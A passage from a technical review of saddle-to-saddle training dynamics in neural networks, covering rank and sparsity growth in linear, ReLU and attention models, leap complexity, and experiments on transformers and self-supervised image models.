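Li and colleagues used the theorem about the first phase to refute the nuclear norm conjecture. Their example is a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix in which the only visible entries are three above the diagonal and their mirror images. The entry in row 1, column 3 is 1, and the entries in row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 3 are R, where R is any number greater than 1.

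With R = 100, the vector (1, 100, 1, 100) multiplied by its own transpose fits all the visible entries. This matrix has rank one and a nuclear norm of 20,002. A rank-two matrix fits the same entries with a nuclear norm of only 400 and no entry larger than 100. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small start converges to the rank-one matrix, as long as the start overlaps with the leading eigenvector. That matrix fills some of the missing entries with 10,000. A second column does not grow because the first one already brings the loss to zero.

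Rank therefore describes the preference better than the nuclear norm does, at least when a rank-one matrix fits. But the algorithm is only a heuristic for finding the lowest rank. It follows one path of local improvements, and the theorem does not rule out a fit of lower rank elsewhere.

Li and colleagues also compared depths. At depth two, if the initialization has size α and the two largest eigenvalues are μ₁ and μ₂, the unwanted part of a rank-one solution is roughly α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁) in size. At greater depth, under extra regularity conditions and with an initialization proportional to the identity matrix, it is at most proportional to α. With α = 10⁻⁶ and μ₂ half of μ₁, the unwanted part is about 0.001 at depth two and on the order of 0.000001 at depth three. Adding layers beyond the third brought little further improvement, which agrees with Arora and colleagues' completion experiments.

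### Three regimes and the first saddle

Networks normally start from random weights whose variance depends on layer width. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) set the variance to w^(−γ), where w is the width, and found that how close the starting point lies to a global minimum and to a saddle depends on whether γ is above or below 1.

| Starting variance | Position of the start in a wide network | Plateaus as the width grows | Preference for low rank |
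|---|---|---|---|
| γ < 1, lazy regime | close to a minimum, far from every saddle | disappear | none |
| γ = 1, mean-field regime | at similar distances from both | keep roughly the same length | hard to characterize |
| γ > 1, saddle-to-saddle regime | close to a saddle, far from every minimum | become longer | yes |

Jacot and colleagues proved the distances in the second column. At γ = 2, for example, making the network a hundred times wider brings the starting point about ten times closer to a saddle. The entries about plateaus come from training four-layer networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000. In a separate experiment, Jacot and colleagues completed a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. In the lazy regime, the learned matrix had almost full rank, and its error on the hidden entries was no lower than the error from predicting zero everywhere. In the saddle-to-saddle regime,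 the error approached zero.

The main theorem of Jacot and colleagues states that, as the starting weights of a fixed-width network shrink to zero, the run leaves the origin along a path on which every layer has rank one and reaches a second critical point. If the corresponding rank-one matrix does not minimize the loss and the network is wide enough, that point is a saddle. The theorem holds with probability one for two or three layers and with probability at least one half for deeper networks, where they could not rule out that the run gets stuck near the origin. It requires the largest singular value of the gradient at the origin to be unique but, unlike the analysis of deeper networks by Li and colleagues, does not require the layers to be balanced at the start.

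Everything after the run reaches the second critical point is conjecture. Jacot and colleagues expect the run to continue through saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a minimum, but they give two reasons why their proof does not extend that far. First, a random start rules out unfavourable directions of escape from the origin, but the run could still approach the next saddle along a direction from which it does not leave in the expected way. Adding a little random noise near each saddle would remove this problem. Second, in networks with more than two layers, the later saddles differ in shape from the one at the origin. All the lower-order derivatives vanish at the origin, whereas the loss around the later saddles curves upwards in some directions and is almost flat in the directions of escape.

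They also reported a run that matches the conjecture on a problem where the data leave the answer open. A four-layer network of width 100 completed a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, and the training loss itself had three plateaus. These corresponded to the origin and the two further saddles that a greedy algorithm similar to that of Li and colleagues also visited.

In this picture, deeper networks stay near the origin longer when their weights start small. At depth two, the time spent there grows only logarithmically as the starting scale α shrinks, but with L > 2 layers it grows like α^(−(L−2)). Making the starting weights ten times smaller therefore makes this time ten times longer at depth three and a hundred times longer at depth four.

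### Proofs of the whole sequence

Jin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent*, proved the later steps for a class of matrix sensing problems. The best rank-s solution is the matrix that best fits the measurements among those with rank at most s and no negative eigenvalues. With small enough starting weights and small finite steps, gradient descent comes as close as desired to the best rank-one solution, then to the best rank-two solution, and so on up to the true matrix. Until it reaches the rank-s solution, all singular values beyond the first s stay close to zero. The result also covers networks too narrow for the true rank, which end at the best solution they can represent.

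The proof first shows that the leading s directions outgrow the rest, as they do in Li and colleagues' analysis of the origin. The network then trains almost exactly like one that can only represent rank s. Jin and colleagues show that a network with this limit moves toward the best rank-s solution once it gets close. The larger network does the same until the next direction grows large enough to change its path.

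In exchange, the measurements must satisfy the restricted isometry property, meaning they preserve the size of every low-rank matrix up to a small relative error δ. Two different low-rank matrices then can't produce the same data, so the answer is open only because higher-rank matrices also fit. The theorem requires δ to be below 10⁻¹², and smaller still when the rank is higher or the singular values are close together. Matrix completion never satisfies the restricted isometry property, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved has rank one, yet all its measurements are zero.

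Jin and colleagues saw the same behaviour with far fewer measurements than the theorem requires. They recovered a 50 × 50 symmetric matrix of rank 5 from 1,000 random measurements, fewer than its 1,275 independent entries. With small starting weights, gradient descent came close to the rank-one truncation of the true matrix, stayed there for a long time, then moved to the rank-two truncation, and continued one rank at a time to the end. With large starting weights, this pattern did not appear. The theorem establishes the order in which gradient descent visits the truncations, but the evidence for how long it stays near each one comes from the experiments.

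Zhang and colleagues' remark that the full sequence has been proved only for the diagonal linear network is therefore a little too strict. For matrix completion, however, the evidence for a rise beyond rank one still rests on Li and colleagues' unproved condition and on experiments. Other work has relaxed the assumptions about the starting weights in matrix factorization. *Gradient descent in matrix factorization* (2023) describes incremental learning from starting weights that need not shrink as the matrix gets larger. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) uses an exact solution to derive the steps for small starting weights of a general shape, as long as the starting matrix is invertible.

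*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) still has the most complete theorem. It covers regression, where there may be more coefficients to find than data points. The network represents each coefficient as a product of two weights. Each saddle is then the best fit that uses only certain coefficients and sets the others to zero, so the number of nonzero coefficients takes the place of rank. The theorem gives every saddle that training visits and the time of every jump, for almost any data, in the limit where the starting weights go to zero.

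The jump times depend on a running total for each coefficient. This total adds up the downhill slope of the loss over time, with time measured in units of the logarithm of the inverse starting scale. A coefficient is zero while its total is strictly between −1 and 1, and it can be positive only while the total is 1 and negative only while the total is −1. The run jumps whenever staying where it is would push some total past one of these limits. It ends at the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which is the counterpart of the nuclear norm for a list of numbers. A norm therefore describes the final answer in this model, as it does for commuting measurements.

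The same rule implies that the number of nonzero coefficients need not rise at every jump. Pesme and Flammarion give an example with two coefficients, whose correct values are −0.2 and 2. The run goes from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and finally to (−0.2, 2). The first coefficient has the wrong sign at first because the inputs are correlated and it partly makes up for the missing second one. When the second coefficient appears, the first returns to zero and stays there until its total has moved from 1 to −1. The loss falls at all three jumps, but the number of nonzero coefficients goes 0, 1, 1, 2.

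## Do non-linear networks also pass from simpler to more complex solutions?

In a linear network, the rank of one matrix counts how many pieces the network has learned. A non-linear network has no matrix with that role, so Zhang and colleagues count effective units instead. They prove, for networks of any depth, that a wide network contains the critical points of every narrower network, and that these points are connected by paths along which the wide network behaves like a narrow one. They then argue that training from small weights stays close to these paths, but this argument relies on approximations for two-layer networks.

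### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Each unit has incoming weights u and outgoing weights v. In an attention head, the key and query weights, which determine how strongly each position draws on the others, count as incoming, and the value weights count as outgoing.

Suppose a network with one hidden neuron, with incoming weights u and outgoing weight v, has reached its best fit. Its loss is above zero because fitting the data exactly takes two neurons, but its gradient is zero. If we add a second neuron with the same incoming weights and split the outgoing weight into 0.7v for the first neuron and 0.3v for the second, the output stays the same for every input. The gradient for each outgoing weight depends only on the neuron's activity and the network's errors, which haven't changed, so it is still zero. The gradient for the incoming weights is also proportional to the neuron's outgoing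 weight, so it is 0.7 or 0.3 times the original gradient, which was zero. The wider network is therefore also at a critical point, although other weights would fit the data better.

Repeating this construction gives critical points at any width and, layer by layer, at any depth. In linear networks these points are always saddles if the wide network can fit the data better than the narrow one does. In other architectures they are saddles under mild conditions, but some can be local minima.

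Fukumizu and Amari had already split neurons in this way and added neurons with zero weights. Zhang and colleagues found further constructions for units with more structure. Doubling the incoming weights of a ReLU neuron doubles its output, so the added neuron's incoming weights can be any positive multiple of the first neuron's. In a linear network, they can be any weighted sum of the existing neurons' incoming weights. These constructions matter because training in the simulations visited saddles with zero, proportional or linearly dependent units, which a plain split did not describe.

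### Relations that gradient flow preserves

Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so under gradient flow they stay identical. The weight settings in which the two neurons are equal form an invariant manifold, a surface that a training path never leaves if it starts there. Zhang and colleagues proved that four kinds of relation persist in this way.

| Property of the units | Relation that persists | Where it applies |
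|---|---|---|
| none needed | two units are equal | every architecture |
| zero weights give zero output | a unit is zero | squaring neurons, linear attention heads |
| output scales with the incoming weights | one unit is a multiple of another | ReLU neurons and kernels (positive multiples only) |
| output is linear in the incoming weights | one unit is a weighted sum of others | linear neurons and kernels |

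Each relation makes one unit redundant. If one ReLU neuron has twice the weights of another in both layers, the pair computes the same function as the smaller neuron alone with its outgoing weight multiplied by five. If 49 of a network's 50 neurons are positive multiples of the remaining one, the network has one effective unit and never gains a second under gradient flow.

These relations also give a path from one saddle to the next. At a saddle with h effective units, a small change to the weights can break exactly one relation. The network then has h + 1 effective units, and the remaining relations continue to hold while the loss falls. The path ends at a critical point of a network with h + 1 units, which is the next saddle if h + 1 units cannot fit the data.

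However, a small random move breaks all the relations at once, and the theorems don't rule out that the network then starts using all its units together. Training follows the route only if the move is chosen so that one relation breaks much faster than the others.

### Differences between directions in the data

In a two-layer linear network, silent alignment can make one relation break first. While the weights are tiny, every neuron's weights grow along mode k like e^(s_k t). By the time the strongest mode has grown from size ε to size 1, the second has reached only about

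ε^(1 − s₂/s₁).

For ε = 0.001 and s₂/s₁ = 1/2, the strongest mode grows by a factor of 1000, while the second grows by a factor of √1000, or about 32, and ends at about 0.03. If the ratio were 0.9, the second mode would already be at 0.5, and the two would not separate cleanly. Li and colleagues found the same exponent for matrix factorization at depth two.

All the neurons now point in nearly the same direction, so the weight matrices are nearly rank one and the network is close to an invariant manifold with one effective unit. Near the next saddle, similar equations apply to the part of the target the network has not yet learned. Zhang and colleagues proved the bound for the simplified equations in which the error stays constant, but their extension to the full run and to later saddles is heuristic. They conjecture that ReLU networks separate in the same way because ReLU is linear on each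 side of zero.

### Differences between units at the start

The cause is different if a unit's output depends on the square of its incoming weights. This is the case for neurons that square their input, and for linear attention heads, which multiply key weights by query weights. A simple model of such growth is dv/dt = v², with the solution

v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t).

Suppose one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0008. The first reaches size 1 at time 999, when the second is still at 0.004. The first started 25% larger and is now about 250 times larger. Under ordinary exponential growth, dv/dt = v, the second would have reached 0.8 by the time the first reached 1. One unit therefore grows much larger than the others, which stay close to zero, even if all directions in the data are equivalent.

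Zhang and colleagues derive the same result for a fuller model with several incoming weights. When one unit reaches a size of order 1, the others are still of order ε. The derivation estimates orders of magnitude and again covers only the equations near the origin. In the 2026 conference version, they call the two cases data-induced and initialization-induced. The first gives low-rank weights, in which many units share each learned direction, and the second gives sparse weights, in which only a few units contribute to the output.

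Zhang and colleagues tested the distinction by changing one condition at a time. When the singular values were equal, the steps of a linear network merged as expected, but linear attention still learned in steps, with shorter plateaus. Adding neurons hardly changed the linear network's curve, while adding attention heads shortened the plateaus. The effect of adding heads fits the explanation, because the largest random starting values lie closer together when there are more values.

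A third test showed that step-like training does not require small starting weights. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network with large, low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation. Its loss fell immediately, because it did not start near a saddle, but plateaus and further drops followed. These depended on starting close to an invariant manifold with too few effective units to fit the data.

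For other activations, the first nonzero term in the expansion around zero indicates how the early growth separates. For tanh this term is linear, but the resulting rank-one weights do not form an invariant manifold. Zhang and colleagues think tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. When they replaced tanh(z) with z·tanh(z), which behaves like z² near zero, neurons emerged one at a time and the steps appeared.

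| Architecture | What rises | What separates the steps | Support for the separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network | rank | directions in the data | theorem for the simplified equations |
| ReLU network | kinks | directions in the data | conjecture and simulations |
| Convolutional network | kernels | directions in the data | theorem for simplified linear equations; conjecture for ReLU |
| Squaring neurons | active neurons | starting weights | order-of-magnitude derivation |
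| Linear attention | heads | starting weights | order-of-magnitude derivation |

In simulations of all five types, on tasks that needed two units, the network plateaued at one effective unit before settling at two. Experiments on trained transformers are a separate and harder test, since the number of units a real task needs is not known.

### Leap complexity

For some targets it is possible to estimate how long each plateau lasts. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz consider inputs made up of d random numbers, each +1 or −1, and targets that depend on only a few of them. One of their targets is

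z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆.

Training has to find these six variables among all d. The leap of a sequence of the terms is the largest number of new variables that any one term adds, and the leap complexity is the smallest leap that any sequence achieves. In the order written above, the terms add one, two and three variables, and no other order has a smaller maximum, so the leap complexity is 3. The last term on its own would have a leap complexity of 6.

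New variables are slow to learn because random starting weights are small, about 1/√d each. The part of the gradient that would strengthen one variable of a k-variable product is proportional to the product of the weights on the other k − 1 variables, so its size is about d^(−(k−1)/2). For d = 100 and k = 4, that is 0.001. Once the network has large weights on some of these variables, those weights no longer shrink the gradient.

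Training on one fresh example per step takes on the order of d^(k−1) steps to find k new variables together, or d steps if k is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 100, the three terms of the target above take on the order of 100, 100 and 10,000 steps.

An extra term can make a target much easier to learn. Learning z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone takes on the order of d³ steps, or a million for d = 100. Learning z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ takes on the order of 100 steps at the same d, because the network finds two variables first and then needs two more. Kernel methods, which describe networks in the lazy regime, need on the order of d⁴ examples for either target.

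The researchers trained five-layer networks on the six-variable target with d between 50 and 400, and the plateaus became more distinct as d grew. If each term adds only one variable, as in z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, the network learns all the variables quickly without stopping at saddles. More complicated terms can therefore follow simpler ones without the loss falling in steps.

These step counts are conjectured for fully connected networks in general. The proof covers two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and a restricted class of targets, in which each term contains the previous one. It also uses a modified training method, in which the hidden layer trains first, with a limit on the size of its weights, and the outgoing weights train afterwards. The hidden neurons then provably learn the groups of variables in order. But the outgoing weights stay fixed and very small during that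 phase, so the theorem does not show that the loss curve has several drops. The evidence for such curves comes from the simulations, which trained both layers together.

### A full proof for two-layer ReLU networks

In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (May 2026), Town, Lewis and colleagues give a proof that covers every step in the training of a ReLU network. They assume that all inputs have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and that the incoming and outgoing weights of each neuron start with the same small size α. As α shrinks to zero, with time measured in units of ln(1/α), the training run approaches a sequence of jumps between saddles. Exactly one new neuron becomes active at each jump.

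The theorem also gives the jump times without any training. Each neuron can fit only the data points to which it responds at the start and whose labels have the same sign as its outgoing weight. For each neuron, keep a running total that starts at 0. It grows at the rate

√(sum of the squared labels of those points that are still unfitted)/n,

where n is the number of data points. When a neuron's total reaches 1, the neuron jumps to the size that fits all its remaining points.

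In a simple example, four data points all have label 1, and two neurons have positive outgoing weights. Neuron A responds to points 1, 2 and 3, and neuron B to points 3 and 4. At first A's total grows at √3/4 = 0.433 and B's at √2/4 = 0.354. A's total reaches 1 at time 2.31, and A then fits its three points, which lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125. B's total is 0.82 at that point. Only point 4 is still unfitted, so B's rate drops to 0.25, and its total reaches 1 at time 3.04. B then becomes active, and the loss falls to zero.

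B needs only 0.73 units of time after the first jump, rather than the 4 it would need from zero, because it keeps the total it had already accumulated. Zhang and colleagues left open whether the current saddle alone determines the next one. In this model it does not, because the totals carry information from earlier plateaus, as they do in the diagonal linear network. The separation also depends on both of the causes above, since each neuron's growth rate depends on the labels and on the random choice of the points to which it responds.

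Town and colleagues trained six neurons on 64 data points, and the loss dropped at the predicted times. Each new neuron typically fits about half of the remaining points whose labels have its sign, so the number of jumps grows only like the logarithm of n. A far wider network, with exponentially many neurons, has one that responds to every positively labelled point and another that responds to every negatively labelled one. Earlier work had shown that such a network needs only two jumps, so more width means fewer and larger steps here.

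The theorem goes beyond Zhang and colleagues' argument because it proves that training follows the route through all the saddles. Its main limitation is that it requires perpendicular inputs, which can't outnumber the input dimensions and which make the neurons interfere with one another less than they would on ordinary data. A neuron that becomes active late may still respond to points that an earlier neuron has fitted, so the proof has to show that this doesn't noticeably worsen the earlier fit. Town and colleagues also assume that once a neuron stops responding to a data point, it never responds to it again, which matches what they see in practice.

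### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

For deeper ReLU networks, the theorems cover training only as far as the first saddle. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how the weights leave the origin during training. While the weights are small, their relative proportions change much faster than their overall size. The proportions settle first, and the weights then grow in those fixed proportions, called an escape direction, as the network leaves the origin.

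The main theorem shows that, in the fastest escape direction, the second singular value of layer ℓ is smaller than the first by a factor of at least order ℓ^(1/4), so layers closer to the output are closer to rank one. This guarantee is weak at ordinary depths. The bound contains a constant that depends on the data and the escape speed, and even if that constant is 1, the bound gives no information about the first 80 layers.

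Experiments show a stronger effect than the theorem guarantees. A six-layer network trained on handwritten digits passed two saddles. After the first, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second dominant value appeared towards the end of training.

The earliest layers can behave differently. Bantzis and colleagues considered a three-layer network and eight points spaced evenly around a circle, with alternating targets. The fastest escape direction in which every layer has rank one has a speed of √2 − 1, or about 0.414, while a direction whose first layer has rank two has a speed of 0.5. When they ran a simplified version of training, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction. Ordinary rank can therefore rise by two at the first step.

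Bantzis and colleagues propose bottleneck rank as a better measure of complexity for these networks. It is the smallest number k such that the network's function can be computed by reducing the input to k numbers and then computing the output from them. Because the later layers have almost rank one, the function after the first escape has a bottleneck rank of about one, even if the first layer has rank two. They conjecture that bottleneck rank then rises gradually from saddle to saddle.

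They also conjecture that sufficiently wide networks find the fastest escape direction. Finding this direction is computationally hard in the worst case, even for shallow networks, and might require exponentially many neurons. In their experiments, the plateaus were more distinct at depth six than at depth four, so small starting weights alone may not produce clear steps in deep ReLU networks.

### The first escape with smooth activations

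Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts for smooth activations such as tanh. The first r layers start with weights of size ε, and the rest start at ordinary size. Up to constant factors, the escape time is

- 1/Γ if r = 1,
- ln(1/ε)/Γ if r = 2,
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ if r is 3 or more.

Here Γ is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each input by its target value and averaging. With ε = 0.01, the plateau lasts on the order of 100/Γ if three layers start small and 10,000/Γ if four do. Jacot and colleagues had found the same dependence on depth in linear networks whose layers all start small. The new result shows that the exponent depends on the number of layers that start small, while the total depth affects only the constant factors.

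The proof uses the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers, which stays constant in linear and ReLU networks under gradient flow. This difference changes in smooth networks, but Rawal and DeWeese derived an exact formula for the change and showed that it is negligible until the network leaves the saddle. They tested the escape law with inputs from the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. After they fixed one constant from a single measurement, the predicted escape times closely matched the observed ones across datasets and starting scales.

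In their second result, the target is a sum of several non-linear features and the network has a single output. All the features then leave the first saddle together, rather than one per step. A network with tiny weights is almost linear, so it responds only to the linear part of each feature, and these parts add up to a single direction. Two equal features that point the same way make Γ twice as large as one feature would. If they are 120 degrees apart and the inputs vary equally in all directions, Γ is the same as for one feature. If they cancel completely, Γ is zero and the escape law no longer applies. A linear network with several outputs can separate its modes at this stage, because the correlation between its inputs and outputs is a matrix with several singular values.

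The condition Γ > 0 excludes targets such as z₁z₂, which have no linear correlation with any input. Leap complexity covers these targets, but the proof that uses it is for two-layer networks. Rawal and DeWeese's theorem also covers training only up to the first escape, so it does not show whether the features separate later.

### What remains unproved for deep networks

None of these papers, the latest from September 2026, proves the whole sequence for a deep non-linear network that starts from small random weights. Such a proof would have to show that the network approaches a second saddle after leaving the origin, and that it leaves this saddle with only a few more effective units.

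One obstacle is that training comes near the invariant manifolds but never lies exactly on them. Zhang and colleagues do not know how close a run must be to a manifold to reach the next saddle before drifting away. In deep linear networks, balanced weights of rank one form an invariant manifold that helps guide the run. In deep ReLU networks, the layers are only approximately rank one after the first escape, and Bantzis and colleagues could not show that the layers stay that way until the second saddle.

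*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* covers part of a later step. It considers networks whose output scales with a power of their weights, and saddles at which some of the weights are zero. A run that starts close enough to such a saddle stays there long enough for the small weights to settle into a direction before they grow. The result does not show that an ordinary run gets that close. The paper also turns this pattern into a training algorithm that repeatedly adds neurons in a well-chosen direction and trains the enlarged network.

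It is also unknown whether every critical point of a wide network comes from a narrower one. If some do not, a network on a plateau might be computing a function that no smaller network could. The known constructions depend only on the architecture, so particular datasets might create additional critical points.

A deep network can gain complexity in more than one place. Zhang and colleagues' theorems allow the number of effective units to rise in any layer, and do not determine which. A network with skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers, might also become more complex by bringing whole layers into use later in training. In simulations of four-layer networks, those whose connections skipped more layers learned faster, because the skipped layers could stay near zero while the others learned. Such a network behaves like a shallower one at first.

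## Do transformers and image models show the same steps on real data?

Practical networks meet few of the conditions in these proofs. They start from weights of ordinary size, learn from photographs or text, and often train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Showing the same steps in such a network requires measuring both the loss, which should have plateaus separated by drops, and the complexity, which should rise at each drop. Most experiments have measured only one of the two.

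### Rank in vision transformers and GPT-2

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, looked at both, but in different networks. An attention head depends on its key and query weights only through the product of two matrices, and on its value and output weights only through their product. The paper's theorem assumes that all these matrices are diagonal, so each diagonal entry of a product is one weight times another, as in the diagonal linear network. The rest of the transformer can be non-linear as long as it is smooth, but only the attention weights are trained.

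As the starting size α shrinks, training alternates between plateaus of a length proportional to ln(1/α) and drops that take a much shorter, bounded time. At most one new entry grows at each drop, so the rank of one product in one head rises by at most one. The theorem covers every stage, but it assumes that no two entries become active at the same moment, that each stopping point is a strict minimum for the weights already in use, and that small disturbances don't change where the run goes next. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked these assumptions in simulations of a single head trained on random data. The head's loss curve had clear steps, some already visible at α = 0.01.

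They then trained complete transformers without these restrictions. They used the photograph collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for vision transformers, which treat an image as a sequence of small patches, and Wikipedia articles from the Wikitext-103 collection for the language model GPT-2. Default starting weights need not have low rank, so the researchers measured the stable rank of each product's change since the start of training. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values of this change divided by the square of the largest one.

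In all four cases, the stable rank of the change rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the starting matrices. The growth was easiest to see on ImageNet and was weak on CIFAR-10. Smaller starting weights on CIFAR-10 made the separate rises more distinct and lowered the final rank.

For the full-size networks, these results show a rise in rank but no plateaus in the loss. Stable rank would also blur any steps. In the earlier example with singular values 4, 2 and 1, the rank goes from 1 to 2 to 3 while the stable rank goes from 1 to 1.25 to 1.31. The published curves also average over the 8 or 12 heads in a layer, which may change at different times. Moreover, a low-rank change added to a high-rank start doesn't make the network's function simple. The theorem doesn't apply to these runs because it excludes losses with exponential tails, such as the cross-entropy loss the researchers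 used.

### Attention patterns in synthetic tasks

Complexity is easier to measure when the structure of the data is known. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) generated sequences in which each token depends on the previous twelve. The twelve positions form three groups of four, and nearer groups influence the next token more. A transformer with one layer of three attention heads can solve the task by giving each head its own group.

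At step 60, all three heads attended mostly to the most important group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had a group to itself. The researchers also trained transformers that could see only the last four or eight positions. The full network's predictions first came close to those of the four-position model, then to those of the eight-position model, and after that the network used all twelve positions. So we know which simpler function the network was close to at each stage, which is rarely possible with natural data.

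The loss fell in three distinct stages when the groups differed greatly in importance, but the stages overlapped when the differences were smaller. When all groups were equally important, the network still learned one group first, because of random differences between the heads, and then learned the other two together. Heads that started out identical learned only the first group, as predicted by the theory that treats attention heads as effective units. With fewer training sequences, the model with the lowest validation loss had passed through fewer stages.

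Yüksel and colleagues also analysed a simplified regression version of the task. They proved that, for a limited time, heads that start nearly equal follow a shared path towards the most important position. In an approximation where the other heads adjust quickly, one head then leaves that path and learns the second position. Meanwhile, the others develop value weights that cancel its unwanted contribution to the output.

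Theorists often simplify attention by merging the key and query weights into one matrix, but this can remove most of the steps in training. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied networks that receive examples of a linear relation in their input and have to apply it to a new case without changing their weights. Their attention heads had no softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into proportions. With merged weights, training had only two fixed points, and the network acquired the ability abruptly. With separate key and query weights, which are closer to practice, training had exponentially many fixed points and showed saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

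*Focus and Dilution* (2026) suggests why attention may start late when all the weights are small. In its model, the matrices outside the attention block become nearly rank one within a time proportional to ln(1/ε), where ε is the initial scale of the weights. The key and query weights stay at size ε during this stage because the term that would make them grow vanishes at the origin.

### Self-supervised image models

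The closest match on real images comes from networks trained without labels. Joint-embedding methods train a network to give similar embeddings to two crops of the same photograph, where an embedding is a list of numbers describing the image. The loss must also keep the network from giving every image the same embedding. Barlow Twins, one such method, does this by penalizing correlations between the different numbers in the embedding.

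Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, first solved this problem for a linear model with one layer. For an embedding with d dimensions, their simplified loss is

(1 − λ₁)² + (1 − λ₂)² + … + (1 − λ_d)²,

where λ_j is the strength of the j-th learned direction. If the weights start small and aligned with the data, each strength follows

dλ_j/dt = 8γ_j λ_j(1 − λ_j),

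where γ_j measures how strongly the two crops agree along that direction. This is again a logistic equation, so the loss starts near d and falls by one each time the model learns a direction. One layer is enough for steps here because the loss multiplies the embeddings of the two crops, and the same weights therefore enter twice.

The researchers then trained ResNet-50, a deep convolutional network, on the STL-10 photographs with Barlow Twins and two related methods, SimCLR and VICReg. With small starting weights and small learning rates, each drop in the loss came with one more large eigenvalue in the correlation or covariance matrix of the embeddings, meaning their rank had risen by one. The hidden layers, which the theory does not cover, showed steps at the same times.

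With standard starting weights and learning rates, the steps were less clean. The eigenvalues still separated into a group of small values and a group of large ones, and moved from the small group to the large group during training. But with Barlow Twins and VICReg, several seemed to move together. A fourth method, BYOL, did not immediately show steps.

These experiments are strong evidence for the general claim because they measured loss and rank together on real photographs. However, rank has to rise if training succeeds, because the Barlow Twins loss can reach zero only when the embedding uses all its dimensions. The informative part of the result is that the dimensions appear one at a time, which the objective does not require.

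### Plateaus in supervised image models

In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) trained networks on labelled data, dividing each network's output by a number γ that they varied from 0.00001 to 100,000. In their simplest model, each of three layers has the same single weight w, which starts at 1, and the output is (w³ − 1)/γ. To reach a target of 1, w has to grow only to about 1.0003 if γ is 0.001, but to about 10 if γ is 1,000. A large γ therefore forces the weights to move far from where they started, as small starting weights do.

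The researchers trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers on image datasets that were enlarged or augmented so that the networks kept receiving new images. At very large γ, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped. Some runs had one or more further steps. During the first plateau, the last hidden layer became increasingly aligned with the labels, a process called silent alignment.

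Staircases in the loss can therefore occur in realistic supervised networks. With enough training, networks with large γ also usually matched or outperformed networks with γ = 1, so a large γ is not just an artificial way to produce staircases. The loss curves show the plateaus that are missing from the 2023 transformer measurements. But Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues tracked alignment and the curvature of the loss and did not report rank during the steps, so their results don't show whether complexity rose between plateaus.

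### Simple statistics before complicated ones

Other experiments test what information in the data a network uses at different times in training. The simplest statistics of a set of images are the mean of each pixel and the covariance, which measures how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics describe relations among three or more pixels. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that convolutional networks and vision transformers first classify CIFAR-10 images by means and covariances, and use higher-order statistics only later. Networks pretrained on ImageNet showed the same order.

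The learning process can be followed exactly in a single neuron. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) explains that the neuron's weights first point along the difference between the two class means. The weights then turn towards Fisher's linear discriminant, the classical rule that also takes the covariance into account. Non-Gaussian statistics improve the neuron further only after that.

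*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose et al., 2024) tested the idea with artificial data that matched real images in low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. Networks did well on these data early in training but lost the ability later. The researchers also edited images of one class to match the low-order statistics of another, and networks early in training treated the edited images as members of the other class. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) found that networks trained to remove noise from images also learn pairwise statistics before higher-order ones.

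An order of learning is weaker evidence than a staircase in the loss, because it can arise without saddles. If one input to a one-layer linear model has four times the variance of another, the model learns half of the first coefficient by time 0.17 and half of the second by time 0.69, but both start growing at the same time and the loss has no plateau. A network could move from means to covariances to higher-order statistics just as smoothly. These statistics also describe what a network responds to in the data, rather than the number of units or the rank it uses. Biderman and colleagues warn that an apparent preference for simple patterns may be a preference for frequent ones.

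In the experiments of Belrose and colleagues, networks lose an ability during training, which is harder to explain as slow progress towards a fixed solution. The loss suggests that the early network computes a different function, one that relies on cues the later network overrides. The change from one function to the other could still be gradual.

### Why the loss of a language model looks smooth

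The loss of a large language model usually falls along a smooth curve, but training may still proceed in steps. One proposal is that the model learns a very large number of skills, each with its own step, and that averaging the loss over all text smooths these steps out.

*Position: Solve Layerwise Linear Models First* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews a version of this idea. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed that smooth scaling laws come from skills whose frequencies follow a power law, so that a few are common and a great many are rare. Nam and colleagues tested this with a set of parity tasks, in which a network must tell whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Their model gives each task two weights that are multiplied together, and each task is learned along a logistic curve at a speed set by the task's frequency. Calibrated on the first task alone, the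 model predicted well when a two-layer ReLU network would learn the others.

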